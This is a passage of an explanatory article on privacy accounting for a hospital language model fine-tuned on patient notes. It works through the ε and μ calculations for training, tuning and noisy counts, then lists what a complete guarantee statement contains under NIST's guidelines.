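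| Training | ε ≈ 11 per note | The code shuffles | Add more noise and use the calculation for a fixed order | 0.5 per run |
| Tuning | Not counted | The hospital reports only the best of four runs | Count all four | 1 for the four runs |
| Output filter | No finite ε | It compares answers with the notes | Block anything in the format of a phone or patient number | 0 |

In the first version, training alone would give a patient with 20 notes a group guarantee of only ε = 20 × 11 = 220. The whole system has no finite ε because of the uncounted steps.

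In the repaired version, the hospital first counts the patients with 1 to 5 notes, 6 to 10, and so on, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each count. One patient can change only one of the counts, and only by 1, so μ = 1/10. The hospital must choose these ranges without looking at the data. Near and Darais (2023), in a draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, explain that if software includes only the ranges that occur in the data, the presence or absence of a range can reveal whether a particular person is included.

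Training now uses shuffled batches of 2,000 patients and σ = 4. The algorithm clips one average gradient per patient, and each patient appears once per pass. One pass has a cost of 1/σ = 0.25, and four passes cost

√(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5

The hospital trains four models in this way, with different learning rates, and compares them on public medical texts. The four runs together have a cost of √(4 × 0.5²) = 1. Adding the noisy counts gives

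μ = √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005

or ε ≈ 4.9 at δ = 10⁻⁶, for everything in one patient's file. If the hospital had counted only the winning run, it would have reported ε ≈ 2.3.

Under the trade-off bound, an attacker with one guess could recover a random four-digit PIN from a patient's file at most 0.33% of the time. For a yes/no diagnosis where both answers are equally likely beforehand, the limit is 84%. The hospital could lower these limits to 0.07% and 69% by choosing the learning rate on public notes and training only once on its own notes, but that learning rate might suit the public notes better than the hospital's.

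The repaired ε is higher than the 1.96 first announced, but only the repaired value applies to the service. Larger batches also require more computation per step, and 40 steps may be too few for the model to learn much from the notes. The calculation does not measure the quality of the answers.

The total still leaves out some information. The guarantee compares a patient's file with a blank one, so it does not hide the number of patients. If a woman's diagnosis also appears in her daughter's file, the two files together have μ = 2.01, and the limit for a PIN that appears in both is about 4.4%. If the hospital retrains next year on the same patients with the same privacy loss, the combined ε rises to about 7.3. The guarantee does not protect people in the public model's pretraining data or staff who type patients' details into the service.

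### What a complete statement contains

NIST's guidelines arrange the conditions for a meaningful guarantee in a pyramid, with ε at the top and the unit of privacy below it. Lower layers include the correctness of the algorithms, security and the way the organization collects its data. In the 2023 draft, Near and Darais explain that each part depends on the parts beneath it. If someone stole the original notes, for instance, the hospital's calculation would be irrelevant. Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025) keep the pyramid in the final version.

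The hospital's statement would need at least the following.

| What to state | The hospital's answer | Closest part of the NIST pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the guarantee | μ = 1.005, or ε ≈ 4.9 at δ = 10⁻⁶ | ε |
| Who and what it protects | Everything in one patient's file, for fine-tuning only | Unit of privacy |
| Every step that used the notes | Noisy counts and four training runs | Algorithms and correctness |
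| How the code forms batches | Shuffling, with the calculation for a fixed order | Algorithms and correctness |
| What happens to the model's answers | A filter that does not consult the notes | Side channels |
| What users can do | Staff can ask any number of questions | Query model |
| Whom patients have to trust | The engineers and administrators who can read the original notes | Threat model, access control and security |
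| Other uses of the same notes | Any exact statistics or earlier models | Treated separately in the 2023 draft |

The pyramid names broad areas, so an organization could discuss its algorithms and forget that it had tuned the learning rate. The proposed deployment registry is more useful because it includes specific questions about cleaning, exploratory analysis and tuning. Software libraries alone don't account for all these steps. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on testing for anonymity under the EU's draft guidelines, notes that libraries such as Opacus track the privacy budget during training. That total can't include a tokenizer built before training began.

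One guarantee in NIST's 2023 draft corresponds to both ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² and ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰. An organization can therefore make its ε look smaller by choosing a larger δ. In NIST's guidance, Near and Darais recommend also publishing the original parameter, which is μ for the hospital, so that others can convert it themselves.

They consider an ε of 1 or less a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most cases, and find the effect of larger values, such as the hospital's 4.9, less clear. They also warn that for text and other unstructured data, it may be difficult or impossible to tell whose data a passage is. This is easier for medical files than for most text because each file has a patient's name on it, but the daughter's file shows that the name is not always enough.

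A full statement should also report attacks on the finished service, with the filter switched on and canaries that went through every step from collection onwards. Canaries added just before training would have missed the leak from deduplication. Ponomareva and colleagues include testing in their guide to synthetic data systems, along with preparing the sensitive data and tracking its later use. Patients will rarely be able to check any of this. Near and Darais intend their guidelines as a first step towards standards under which an independent body could certify such systems.
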